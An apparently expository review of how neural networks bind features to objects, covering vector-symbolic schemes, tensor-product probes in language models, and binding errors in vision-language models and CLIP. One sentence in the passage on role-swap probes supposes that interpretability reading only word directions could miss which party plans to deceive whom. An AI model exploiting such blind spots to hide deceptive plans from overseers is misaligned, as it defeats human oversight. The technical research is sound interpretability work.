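The number of items that one sum can hold grows roughly in proportion to its number of dimensions. *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information* (2020) found that a sum could hold about 50 random vectors in 256 dimensions, 100 in 512 and 200 in 1,024, or half as many under a stricter standard. A simple calculation gives similar limits. The sum of m perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length √m, so its cosine with each of them is 1/√m. Its cosine with an unrelated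 random vector in D dimensions is typically around 1/√D. The study's looser threshold was twice that, and 1/√m falls below it when m exceeds D/4, which is 256 for 1,024 dimensions. The measured limits are somewhat lower because individual cosines vary.

These figures are for sums of unbound vectors. A sum can hold fewer bound pairs, because approximate unbinding adds noise. A longer list of known vectors also makes mistakes more likely, because the noise is more likely to resemble one of them. Recovering every object from a sum is harder still when there is no given colour or shape to start from. *Efficient Vector Symbolic Architectures from Histogram Recovery* (2025) divides that task into two steps, first separating the sum into bound pairs and then factoring each pair into its attributes.

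### References across positions

A language model can spread a scene over many positions instead of encoding it in one vector. In "a red square and a blue circle", the vector at "square" can include a pointer to the position of "red". Wattenberg and Viégas write this as t + Ap, where t is the vector for the word, p is a code for the other position, and A is a slot matrix like those used in additive binding.

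A network can also join "red" and "square" by giving both the same arbitrary tag, which a later layer matches. Researchers have found such tags in trained language models, and *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that these models combine several signals to retrieve an entity. If the tags for two entities are too similar, the network may attach a correctly represented property to the wrong entity.

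*Attention as Binding* (2025) proposes that attention works as an approximate form of binding. At each position, an attention head computes a key, which acts as a role, and a value, which acts as a filler. It takes the inner product of a query with every key, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted sum of the values. As with tensor products, overlapping keys cause interference.

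But attention can suppress much of this interference. Suppose the keys are the overlapping vectors for red and blue from above, the values are "square" and "circle", and the query is the red vector. The query's inner products with the keys are 1 and 0.6, and the standard exponential weighting returns 60% square and 40% circle. Multiplying the query by 10 changes the mix to 98% and 2%. Whether a particular head is this selective depends on its training.

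The table compares the schemes for a vocabulary of 100 colours and 100 shapes.

| Scheme | Size | What limits the number of pairs | New pairs of familiar parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector for every combination | 10,000 units | Only the number of detectors | Need a new detector |
| Matrix for each slot | Any length, shared by all slots | Interference, which grows with each slot | Work at once in an existing slot |
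| Tensor product | 10,000 entries with perpendicular parts, fewer with overlapping ones | Overlap between roles | Work at once |
| Circular convolution | Any length | Noise, with fewer than about 200 pairs in 1,024 dimensions | Work at once |
| References across positions | One vector per position | The number of tags or positions the network can tell apart | Work at once |

### Which schemes trained networks use

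McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They guess the fillers and roles in each input, then fit vectors for these, a matrix W and a constant vector b so that W(Σ filler ⊗ role) + b is as close as possible to the network's activation vector. They then replace the network's activations with the formula's output and check whether the network still gives the right answer.

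With the formula, ten small networks trained to reverse lists of letters answered correctly at least 99.98% of the time when each letter's role was its position counted from both ends. They did poorly when every letter had the same role, which reduces the formula to a plain sum. On six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and language, the language model GPT-OSS-20b's accuracy with the formula stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its accuracy without it.

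The researchers also edited individual pairs. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as an adjective of the object and added the vector for "polite" as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS then answered as if the economists were polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, about 90% succeeded, so the model evidently uses this structure.

A network with a separate vector for every pair could also produce these results. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs, such as the letter C in third place, while fitting the formula, and tested it on inputs that contained them. If each pair had its own unrelated vector, the formula could match withheld fillers to their places only by chance, and with three fillers it would be right one time in six. It did much better than that for almost all the networks, although not for GPT-OSS on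 arithmetic. This is strong evidence that the networks compose fillers and roles systematically, but it does not show that they can handle new combinations, because the researchers withheld the pairs only from the formula, not from the networks' training.

The method also can't show which binding scheme a network uses. For any fixed role, W(filler ⊗ role) is a matrix multiplied by the filler, as in additive matrix binding. Circular convolution is also a special case of W(filler ⊗ role). McCoy and colleagues accept this limitation because their hypothesis concerns what these schemes have in common. So there is good evidence that trained networks use some scheme from this family, but the idea that they use Plate's circular convolution remains a proposal.

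The fit is also imperfect. Zhang and McCoy's similar formula for simple sentences explained over 90% of the variance in models designed to turn a sentence into one vector, but little more than 60% in some general language models. McCoy and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS's activations at the final full stop. It got 71% exactly right from the real activations and 96% from the formula's cleaned-up versions. They attribute the decoder's errors to the model's vectors following the scheme only approximately, which seems plausible.

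*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) reports similar structure in a network trained on Othello games. The probe learns one vector for each of the 64 squares and one for each possible state of a square (the current player's piece, the opponent's piece or empty). It read the board with 99% accuracy using 58% as many parameters as separate linear probes. Most of that saving requires no shared structure, since choosing among three states depends only on two differences between scores. Better evidence of shared structure is that 52 dimensions were enough for the 64 square vectors. Changing the contents of a square in the recovered matrix also changed the network's predicted moves almost exactly as the rules of Othello require.

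The binding may lie outside the directions that are easiest to interpret. Dawlah and colleagues tested three language models on sentences in which the same people swap roles. Linear probes on the full activation vector recovered who did what to whom almost perfectly. Probes on a small subspace whose directions correspond to words did worse than probes on a random subspace of the same size. Someone reading only the word directions might therefore see "model", "user", "plan" and "deceive" without being able to tell who plans to deceive whom.

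All of these positive results come from networks that process sequences. For images, Wattenberg and Viégas cite a study that looked for tensor-style binding in CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, and found largely negative results.

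## Do image models know which features belong to which object?

People also pair features wrongly when they are rushed. In 1982 the psychologists Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt briefly flashed coloured letters at volunteers, who also had to report digits. The volunteers often gave one letter the colour of another. They did this more often than they reported a colour that had not appeared, so misread colours could not fully explain the errors. Treisman and Schmidt called these reports illusory conjunctions.

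The same comparison also applies to image models. If a model pairs features with the wrong objects, it should mistakenly report the colour of another object in the image more often than a colour that no object has.

### Vision-language models in 2024

*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) tested four models that take images and text and answer in text: GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One task was to say whether an image contained a green L. All the other letters were red Ls or green Ts, so neither colour nor shape alone was enough to identify the target. Accuracy was about 90% with five letters and fell substantially as the number rose towards 50. When the target was the only green circle among red circles, every model was right every time, however many circles there were.

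Crowding alone therefore did not make the models fail. But colour was the only feature this comparison tested separately. A model that could not tell a small L from a small T would also pass the easy task and fail the hard one, and that would be a failure to recognise a feature rather than a binding error.

Another task varied the opportunities for mispairing features. The models had to list every object in scenes of 10 to 15 flat shapes or 8 to 12 solid ones. Campbell and colleagues call a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle a feature triplet, because recombining their features could produce a yellow X that is not in the scene. The models made more errors in scenes with more triplets. Binding errors would be expected to produce this pattern, but the score counted every difference between the model's list and the true one, including misread features.

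GPT-4V did better with fewer objects per image. It identified all the features correctly in 85% of trials when three pairs of shapes shared one image, and in 100% when each pair had its own image. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 100% either way. Campbell and colleagues attribute the errors to interference between objects that share features. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) largely removed these errors by training models to point to objects one at a time.

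### What newer models get right and wrong

These scores are now out of date. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, asked models to find a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were each right on 49 of 50 images (98%). They still found the target when Wick blurred the letters, so they had no trouble with small shapes.

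Nearly all of GPT-4o's errors in this test were misses, where it answered "no" although a red T was there, not illusory conjunctions. A network that held only a list of features would always answer "yes", because it would register "red" and "T" in every image.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, found errors that fit this description better. They asked 1,250 people and three lightweight models from 2025 to find a yellow square among up to 256 shapes, testing colour and shape both separately and together. The models made errors in under 5% of the colour searches and were also accurate in the shape searches. When the other shapes were yellow circles and blue squares, the models missed the yellow square in at most 9% of the images that had one, but reported a yellow square in more than half of the most crowded images that had none.

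The hardest condition added textured yellow squares, and in three-dimensional scenes the models then mostly missed the target. But even when texture was the only difference, the models missed about half the targets in the most crowded images, so some of the errors in the hardest condition are probably missed parts rather than binding errors.

Even small models now do well on simple scenes. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports how well five open models identified where objects were relative to each other. Four of them scored at least 96% on synthetic scenes, but only 62–88% on a harder test called What'sUp.

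The most direct measurement of binding errors in photographs comes from *InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which asks models about photographs of three to six objects of the same class. For a row of cars, it might ask for the colour of the leftmost car or the position of the red one. It counts a wrong answer as misbinding if the answer is true of another object in the photograph. Gemini 3.5 Flash made this error on 5.8% of all questions, Qwen3-VL-Plus on 9.3%, and five smaller open models on 14–34%.

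Six of the seven models gave these borrowed answers more often than answers that matched no object in the group, as Treisman and Schmidt's volunteers did. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the exception, with 5.8% borrowed answers and 9.7% that matched no object. Some borrowed answers must be coincidences, since a misread colour can happen to match another car's.

Xu and colleagues also found that 77–85% of the borrowed answers came from an immediate neighbour, which they take as evidence that neighbouring objects compete. The effect is smaller than it sounds, because most groups have only three objects and a model that picked another member at random would pick a neighbour about 60% of the time. About a quarter of the questions also mention a neighbour, for instance by asking for the colour of the car to the right of the red one.

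Scores fall much further in crowded photographs. In *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026) asked people and models about objects surrounded by an average of 48 others of the same category. On real images, people got 89.3% right and the best model, GPT-5, got 52.8%. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash got about 46%. Always giving the most common answer for each type of question would have scored 34.3%.

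Not all of the rest of GPT-5's answers were binding errors. The questions identify their target by long descriptions, which a model can misunderstand. Marking the target in the image instead raised accuracy by about 15 points on average. Cropping the image around the target, which enlarges it and removes many of the objects it could be confused with, raised the average accuracy of 13 open models from 39.5% to between 48% and 49%. That is still low, so the models may often have misread the attribute itself. They got the type of a pillow wrong 26% of the time, but its colour 78% of the time.

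Models can also answer some questions about photographs by guessing from the wording. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) tested six models on 500 questions about relations such as a man wearing pants. The models still got 66–95% right when a plain grey image replaced the photograph, presumably because the reverse relation, pants wearing a man, makes no sense. Tests with coloured shapes avoid this problem because a red circle is as plausible as a blue one.

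### Measuring binding in bits

A model that gives wrong answers about which features belong to which object may have failed to record the pairing, or may have recorded it and failed to use it. To distinguish these cases, *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information a network's activation vectors contain about the objects in an image.

Two lists of zeros and ones describe each image. The feature code F has an entry for each feature, which is 1 if the feature appears anywhere in the image. The object code O has an entry for each possible object, such as "red square", which is 1 if that object is present. An image of a red square and a blue circle has the same F as an image of a blue square and a red circle, but a different O. Anyone who knows O can work out F, but not the other way round.

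Let Z be the network's representation of the image. The binding information in Z is the mutual information

I(O;Z) = H(O) − H(O|Z)

where H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects before seeing Z, and H(O|Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities.

This quantity includes information about features as well as pairings. Suppose four images are equally likely. Two show a square and a circle in red and blue, one image for each pairing of colour and shape, and the other two do the same in green and yellow. H(O) is then 2 bits. If a network only adds up the features, its representation contains information about which colours are present but not about which shape has which colour. I(O;Z) is still 1 bit, half of the maximum.

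Conditioning on F removes this credit. Because O determines F, the part that remains is a simple difference:

I(O;Z|F) = I(O;Z) − I(F;Z)

In the example this is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, which is the right answer for a plain sum.

To estimate H(O|Z), Huang and colleagues train probes to predict O from Z and measure how much probability the probes assign to the true answer. There are too many possible object codes to predict O in one step, so the probes predict one object at a time, with the true answers for the earlier objects as extra input. An imperfect probe makes the remaining uncertainty look larger than it is, so the estimate of I(O;Z) tends to be too low. The conditioned version subtracts one such estimate from another, so it can be too high or too low.

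### Eighteen objects in one image

The main experiment uses 8 colours and 8 shapes, which make 64 possible objects. For each image, the researchers choose 6 colours and 6 shapes at random, and then 18 of the 36 combinations, so that every chosen colour and shape appears. They place the objects at random without overlap. There are about 9 billion ways to choose 18 combinations out of 36, or about 33 bits. On the test images, H(O) is 39.9 bits and H(F) is 7.0 bits, so the pairing of colours with shapes accounts for the other 32.9 bits.

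The network is DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer that divides an image into small square patches. Its final layer has one activation vector for each patch, called a spatial token, and one for the whole image, called the summary token.

A probe could do fairly well on this task without using the image. Calling every object absent would be correct for 46 of the 64 objects (71.9%), and calling every feature present would be correct for 12 of the 16 features (75%). Huang and colleagues therefore report how much of the error left by these guesses a probe removes. From the summary token, their best probe removed 91% of the error for features but only 64% for objects, which corresponds to accuracies of about 98% and 90%.

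The 64% does show that the summary token holds some binding information. A probe with information about every feature but not their pairings could rule out the 28 objects with an absent colour or shape. Half of the other 36 are present, and the probe could do no better than chance on those 36, so it would again classify 46 of the 64 objects correctly.

The table gives the results in bits.

| Where the probe looks | Type of probe | Binding information, out of 39.9 bits | Part left after conditioning on F, out of 32.9 bits |
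|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 5.7 (14.3%) | 0.3 (0.8%) |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 17.9 (44.9%) | 12.5 (37.9%) |
| Summary token | Deep network | 19.4 (48.5%) | 13.9 (42.4%) |
| All spatial tokens | Attention followed by quadratic | 36.8 (92.2%) | 31.0 (94.1%) |

The linear probe recovered almost nothing about the pairing. A researcher who used only linear probes, as many do, could conclude that the summary token is just a list of features. Quadratic probes do better because they can respond to the combination of red and square. Huang and colleagues also tried a quadratic probe that used the same colour weights for all red objects and the same shape weights for all squares. It recovered only 2.4 bits less than a probe with separate weights for every object, which suggests that the network stores pairings in a fairly systematic way.

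### Lost in the summary, or never used?

The spatial tokens and the summary token both come from the network's final layer. Probes read features about equally well from both, removing 91–92% of the baseline error, but the pairings were much harder to read from the summary token. This suggests that the final layer still contains nearly all the binding information, but that about half of it is missing from the summary token.

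A plausible reason is that the objects do not overlap, so a patch in the middle of a red square shows only that square. If the patch's vector encodes both "red" and "square", their shared location binds them, and the probe only has to find the right patch. When the target object was present, the probe's attention was almost always highest on a patch that contained it. The summary token, however, has to encode all 18 objects in a single vector, without separate locations to distinguish them.

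There is strong but not conclusive evidence that the summary token loses information about which features belong to which object. The two best probes had different designs, and a better one might recover more from the token. But a deep network recovered only slightly more from it than a quadratic probe with far fewer parameters, so it is less likely that the probes missed a large amount of information.

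The 92.2% for the spatial tokens means that the network has preserved the pairings of colour and shape in a form that a fairly simple probe can read, not that it has computed them. The original pixels already contain all the information about which colour goes with which shape, and no layer can add to it. Something similar seems to hold for photographs. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) tests this with pairs of questions about two objects of the same category but different colours in one image, so that a single colour for the whole image cannot answer both.

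Most vision-language models pass the spatial tokens, not the summary, to their language component, so a poor summary alone cannot explain their binding errors. The pairing may well reach the language component and go unused, which is the "unused arrangement" described earlier. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's own later layers may be unable to read what their probes can decode. They trained the probes specifically to find pairings, using 39,200 labelled images, whereas a language component has to learn this as a by-product of answering questions. Establishing whether the language component uses the pairings requires a causal intervention. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, traced binding errors to the mechanisms that vision-language models use to keep track of objects by location.

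### CLIP and the swapped captions

The summary matters more for CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for captions. Each encoder produces a single vector, and training raises the cosine similarity between the vectors of an image and its own caption. To test for binding, researchers compare an image of an orange square and a blue triangle with two captions, the correct one and "an orange triangle and a blue square". They count the caption whose vector has the higher cosine similarity to the image's as CLIP's choice.

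Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported in 2023 that CLIP does poorly on tests of this kind. Its choices resemble those of a "bag of words" model, which represents the words in a caption but not how they go together. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, reproduced this result. They found that the image vectors and the caption vectors each distinguish the two pairings, and that the failure arises when CLIP compares an image vector with a caption vector.

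A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first entry of each vector stands for the features that both captions mention. The image encoder records the pairing in the second entry and the text encoder records it in the third:

image: (1, 1, 0)

correct caption: (1, 0, 1)

swapped caption: (1, 0, −1)

An image with the colours swapped would be (1, −1, 0). Both encoders have kept the pairing of colours with objects, but each image's inner product with either caption is 1, so the inner products don't show which caption is correct. Moving the third entry of each caption vector into second place changes the captions to (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0). Each image's inner product is then 2 with the correct caption and 0 with the other. Koishigarina and colleagues use a learned linear transformation for this step. When they apply it to the caption vectors before comparing them with the images,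 CLIP picks the correct caption much more often.

Part of the problem lies in the image encoder. Huang and colleagues measured CLIP on scenes with up to 7 colours and 7 shapes, using the summary token together with the average of the spatial tokens. In the most complex scenes, they recovered 47.7% of the binding information that remains after conditioning on F. They recovered 56.4% from a version of CLIP that takes larger images and 41.8% from DINOv2. The share was higher in scenes with fewer colours and shapes.

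The two results are compatible. With two objects, the image encoder has few pairings to lose, and the comparison is the main problem. In crowded scenes, the image vector probably also lacks some of the pairings, and no transformation of the captions can restore them. The problem is worse when objects hide one another. For DINOv2, the recovered share rose from 45.0% to 58.7% when a higher camera reduced the overlap.

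*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) goes further and attributes the problem to the geometry of the method. It argues that no space of single vectors compared by cosine can meet all the requirements of an ideal code for content, attributes, locations and negation. It proposes comparing individual image patches with individual words instead, which avoids compressing the image into one vector. The argument sets a limit on ideal performance but does not establish how often a real model will choose the wrong caption, and Koishigarina and colleagues' results suggest that models can improve a good deal within that limit.

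### The arrangement of parts within one object

Arrangement matters within single objects too. To form a bicycle, the wheels, frame and handlebar must be in the right places relative to one another. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNets, networks that ignore arrangement almost completely. A BagNet processes each small patch of an image separately, computes how strongly it supports each class, and combines the results without regard to where the patches were. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a BagNet using patches of 33 by 33 pixels had the correct class among its five highest-scoring classes for 87.6% of the images.

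A high score on ImageNet is therefore poor evidence that a network represents how an object's parts fit together. Other networks may still be sensitive to arrangement. For example, the car detector that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1 responds to windows above wheels.

Baker and Elder (2022) tested for such sensitivity more directly in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*. They altered animal silhouettes so that the details of the outline stayed the same but the overall configuration was wrong. People found the altered animals harder to recognise, while the convolutional networks did about as well as before. Changes to training and architecture meant to make the networks more like the brain did not alter this.

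The networks may not have been making an error. If a bear with its parts in the wrong places still looks more like a bear than like any other animal on the list, "bear" is a reasonable answer. The experiment shows that these networks recognised animals without relying on the overall configuration, but not that this led them to give false answers.

Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* by using pairs of images made from the same pieces, arranged to depict two different objects. A network that ignores the arrangement would give both images the same label, so it must get at least one of them wrong. The test is similar to swapping the colours of a square and a circle, but it rearranges the pieces of a single object.

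Scores varied widely across 86 networks. The BagNet stayed at chance, as expected. DINOv2 and two networks trained to match images with text, SigLIP2 and EVA-CLIP, were among the best, and their high scores depended on exchanging information between distant parts of the image. So the finding from 2022 does not hold for vision networks in general. DINOv2 did well here even though its summary token lost about half the binding information in scenes of 18 objects. Representing how the parts of one object fit together seems to be a different and perhaps easier task than keeping the features of many objects separate.

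There is less evidence on the newest vision-language models. One of Wick's tests comes close, because a T and an L consist of the same two strokes in different arrangements. Asked to find a black T among as many as 31 black Ls, Claude Opus 4.8 made no errors, and GPT-5.5 was right at least 96% of the time at every display size. These shapes are very simple and familiar, so the result may not carry over to animals. Claude Opus 4.8 also failed on a simpler task that involves a single feature and no arrangement. When all the bars in an image were vertical, it reported a tilted one in 49 of 100 cases.

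## Why does reusing features across objects cause errors?

A network that uses the same "red" direction for every red object can apply what it learns about red squares to red circles. The shared direction also makes the representations of the two objects overlap. Suppose each object's vector is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, all perpendicular and of length 1. The vectors for a red square and a red circle then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because they share one of their two directions, while those for a red square and a blue circle have a cosine similarity of 0. A conjunctive code, which represents each combination of features with its own direction, could also reduce the similarity between the red square and the red circle to 0, but the network would have to learn about each separately.

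Several researchers think this overlap explains why vision-language models make more errors when the objects in a scene share features. If they are right, the errors come from the same reuse of features that lets the models handle new combinations. Recording each object's location does not remove the overlap, because a blue object in the upper left corner and a blue object in the lower right still share "blue" (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023, *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*).

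### The curse of generalisation

The argument began as an explanation of limits on human thought. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller noted that people can keep about seven items in mind, and that they have a similar limit when matching a tone to one of several reference tones. He could not rule out that this similarity was a coincidence. In *No Coincidence, George*, Frankland, Webb and colleagues propose a common cause, which they call the curse of generalisation. An earlier version by Frankland, Webb and Cohen called it the curse of compositionality.

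How many states of the world a system can represent with a given code length is different from how many separate items it can process at the same time. Compositional coding and "semantic" coding both help with the first. Semantic coding gives similar values similar representations, so someone who knows that red berries are poisonous will also be wary of orange ones. But both kinds of coding bring codes closer together, which makes them easier to confuse.

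The size of the effect depends on which kind of structure is involved. Take 1,000 objects with a code of 1,000 bits each. Without any structure, every pair of codes can differ in about 500 bits. If half the bits encode colour and half encode shape, a red square and a red circle agree on the whole colour half and can differ in only about 250. If the objects vary along a single scale, such as hue, and the codes are evenly spaced along it, neighbours differ in 1 bit. (Frankland and colleagues' formulas give nearly twice as much in the first two cases, because they rely on an upper bound that binary codes of this size cannot reach.)

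Reusing features should do little harm by itself if the noise is low, because codes that differ in 250 bits remain distinguishable even if noise flips 100 of them. Similar values of one feature seem to be the more serious problem, since a single flip can turn one hue into the next.

A simulation by Frankland and colleagues supports this. It confused objects even though it always stored each object's two feature values together. Each feature had 256 possible values. In one test, the model had to judge which of two objects was closer to a third. In the other, it was given one feature of an object and had to report the other feature. The researchers varied how quickly the similarity between two values fell with the distance between them. A moderately slow decline was best for the first test, but the slower the decline, the worse the model did on the second, especially with many objects. At settings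 that suited generalisation, capacity was about 2.5 bits, enough to tell apart about six equally likely items.

Frankland and colleagues describe two ways to avoid these errors. A system can change how it encodes objects, either by adding separate representations for common feature combinations or by encoding features more precisely. Adding representations usually takes long experience, though, and doesn't help with combinations the system has never encountered. The system can also process objects one at a time, which takes longer.

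### A formula for the tradeoff

Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2026) proved a formal version of the argument in *Bound by Semanticity*. In their simplest model, the similarity of two items is 1 if they are within ε of each other and 0 otherwise. Let b be the fraction of all possible items within ε of a given one, so a larger b means that the model treats more items as alike. The model receives n items and a probe, then chooses one of the items, with probability proportional to each item's similarity to the probe. If every similarity is 0, it chooses at random.

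In the generalisation test, the model has to choose which of two random items is closer to a random probe. It is certain to be right if exactly one item is within ε, which happens with probability 2b(1 − b), and otherwise it guesses. Its accuracy is therefore

p_S = 1/2 + b − b²

This is highest, at 75%, when b is 1/2.

In the identification test, the probe is identical to one of the n items. Each of the other n − 1 items falls within ε of it with probability b. If k of them do, the model has k + 1 equally good candidates and picks the right one with probability 1/(k + 1). Averaging over k gives

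p_I = [1 − (1 − b)ⁿ] / (nb)

For two items, the accuracy is 1 − b/2. For many items, it is close to 1/(bn), where n is the number of items, so doubling n roughly halves the accuracy.

| Share of items treated as alike (b) | Generalisation, 2 items | Identification, 2 items | Identification, 10 items | Identification, 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 20% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 95% | 65% | 20% |
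| 0.01 | 51% | 99.5% | 96% | 79% |

The accuracy of pure guessing also falls as 1/n, so the model's 1/n decline is less severe than it seems. A more informative measure is n × p_I, the number of items the model would get right if asked about each in turn. As n grows, this number levels off at 1/b, which is 2 items when b is 0.5 and 10 when b is 0.1. The model's capacity is therefore fixed for a given b, and it shrinks as generalisation improves (up to b = 1/2).

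The result depends on the cutoff at ε. Nurisso and colleagues note that if similarity falls exponentially with distance and the model can compute even tiny similarities exactly, a steeper fall improves performance on both tests until it is perfect. The tradeoff appears once the model can no longer distinguish small similarities, for instance because of noise or a ReLU that sets negative values to zero. The formulas also assume that items are evenly spaced, and uneven spacing lowers p_S further.

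Such a cutoff appeared during training in a small network of the kind Elhage and colleagues used, with 50 items in 10 dimensions. Training the network to reconstruct its input improved identification but not generalisation. Training it to judge distances on a circle improved both until the network reached the predicted limit. After that, identification kept improving while generalisation declined. The simplest formulas described this only roughly, but a version in which similarity declines steadily to zero fitted well. The researchers also trained an image classifier on photographs of birds. The more weight they gave to judging which species were close evolutionary relatives, the worse it became at telling species apart.

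The evidence is weaker for larger models. Language models became less accurate at saying which of two birth years was closer to a third when the third was far from both, which suggests a cutoff. But Nurisso and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown the tradeoff itself in large vision-language models. The newest models' scores also seem hard to reconcile with a large b. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were right 98% of the time when they searched for a letter among 32. That task was a yes-or-no question rather than an identification test, but a model would need a b of about 0.0013 to identify one of 32 items that reliably.

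The theorem also covers only representations that are not compositional. It describes how a model might confuse red with orange, an error about a part, but not how it might put red on the wrong shape. Nurisso and colleagues' simulations with up to eight features suggest that extra features ease the conflict, because items that are close on one feature are often far apart on another. The formula therefore makes it plausible that overlap limits how many objects a model can handle at once, but it can't predict how often a real model will make binding errors.

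### Overlap in three vision-language models

In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) looked for the overlap in three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3. They used the activation vectors that the image encoder passes to the language component. To find a direction for "red square", they made 81 images of a single red square in different positions, averaged the vectors for the object, subtracted the overall average and scaled the result to length 1. They did this for all 36 combinations of six colours and six shapes.

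In all three models, two objects with the same colour or the same shape had more similar vectors than two objects that shared neither. The similarity depended little on which colour or shape they shared. This is what we would expect if each object's vector were the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction.

Haputhanthri and colleagues reached the same conclusion with 16 coloured letters. They computed the similarity of every pair of letters in a model and compared the results with two ideal patterns. In the compositional pattern, letters that share one feature have an intermediate similarity. In the conjunctive pattern, each letter is similar only to itself. Qwen2.5-VL's similarities correlated at 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one. A purely compositional code would also correlate at 0.63 with the conjunctive pattern if sharing one feature counts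 as a similarity of 0.5, because both patterns treat each letter as perfectly similar to itself. The second figure is therefore not evidence that the code is partly conjunctive. Gemma 3's correlations were 0.62 and 0.46, so neither pattern describes it as well.

Savietto and colleagues then tested whether errors increase with overlap. They showed the models scenes with 2 to 40 distractors (objects other than the target) and asked, for example, whether there was a purple heart. For each scene, they found the distractor whose vector had the highest cosine with the target's. They binned the scenes by this cosine and computed the accuracy in each bin. Across the three models, the correlation between cosine and accuracy ranged from −0.90 to −0.97 when the target was present and from −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent.

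These correlations are between averages, so they are much stronger than correlations for single images. Suppose accuracy falls in even steps across five equally large bins, from 95% in the first to 75% in the last. The correlation across bins is exactly −1, but the correlation between an image's bin and whether the model answers it correctly is only about −0.2. The published figures show that accuracy falls steadily as similarity rises, but they don't show that similarity accounts for most individual errors.

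The search task also cannot separate the effect of overlapping vectors from the effect of shared features in the image. The researchers varied how many distractors had the target's colour or shape, and any such distractor raises the highest cosine similarity. The correlation could look much the same if the models confused purple stars with purple hearts for a reason other than vector overlap.

A second task avoids part of this problem. The models saw 4 to 12 coloured squares and had to choose the one closest in colour to another square. Savietto and colleagues measured confidence by how far the score of the chosen answer exceeded the average score of the others. They then tried to predict confidence from how clearly the chosen colour stood out as the most similar. The correlation was 0.78–0.84 when they measured similarity by the cosines between the models' colour vectors, and 0.60–0.66 when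 they used distance on the colour wheel. The vectors thus explain some of the models' uncertainty that the physical colours do not, although the two measures were about equally good at predicting which square a model would choose.

All of this evidence is correlational. To show that overlap causes the errors, researchers would have to reduce the overlap inside a model and check whether the model makes fewer errors.

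### Why overlap causes both misses and false sightings

Similar distractors made the models miss the target when it was present and report it when it was absent. Both errors can arise if overlapping features make scenes with and without the target harder to tell apart.

Suppose a model is searching for a red square among 20 distractors. Each object gives a reading of 1 if it matches both features, 0.5 if it matches one and 0 if it matches neither. An attention head takes a weighted average of the readings, with weights proportional to e³ for objects that match one feature and e⁶ for objects that match both.

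| Distractors | Reading with the target | Reading without it |
|---|---|---|
| Share no feature with the target | 0.95 | 0 |
| Each share one feature with the target | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Suppose the model answers "yes" whenever the reading is above 0.6, and noise shifts the reading by up to 0.2 in either direction. The model makes no errors in the first row. In the second row, noise can push 0.75 down to 0.55, which is a miss, or 0.50 up to 0.70, which is a false alarm. The distractors lower the reading when the target is present by drawing attention away from it, and raise the reading when the target is absent because they half-match it.

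This also suggests why different models tend to make different errors. A model with a high threshold will mostly miss targets, as GPT-4o did when searching for a red T, and one with a low threshold will mostly report absent targets, as three lightweight models did when searching for a yellow square.

The numbers are invented, but there is evidence for the part about attention. Haputhanthri and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL scenes of 50 objects, with one target and about equal numbers of distractors that shared its colour, its shape or neither. The model attended more to the distractors that shared a feature with the target than to the others.

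### Accurate probes that fail to steer

A direction computed from averages may have nothing to do with how the model works, so Savietto and colleagues also tested their directions by steering. To turn a red square (A) into a blue triangle (B), they changed every activation vector h in the image to

h′ = h − (h·v_A)v_A + (h·v_A)v_B

This removes the component along the direction for A and adds the same amount along the direction for B. A trial counted as successful only if the model then reported a blue triangle, no longer reported a red square, and still reported a third object, C.

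They compared the averages with directions from probes. Their main probe learned which patches to attend to and detected each combination with 98–99.9% accuracy on new images. They also tried a cleaned-up version that kept only the ten main directions in which the 36 probe vectors varied, the number needed if six colours and six shapes combine independently. A simpler probe used the average of all the patches and was 73–89% accurate.

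| Source of the direction | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main probe | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Main probe, cleaned up | 44% | 47% | 18% |
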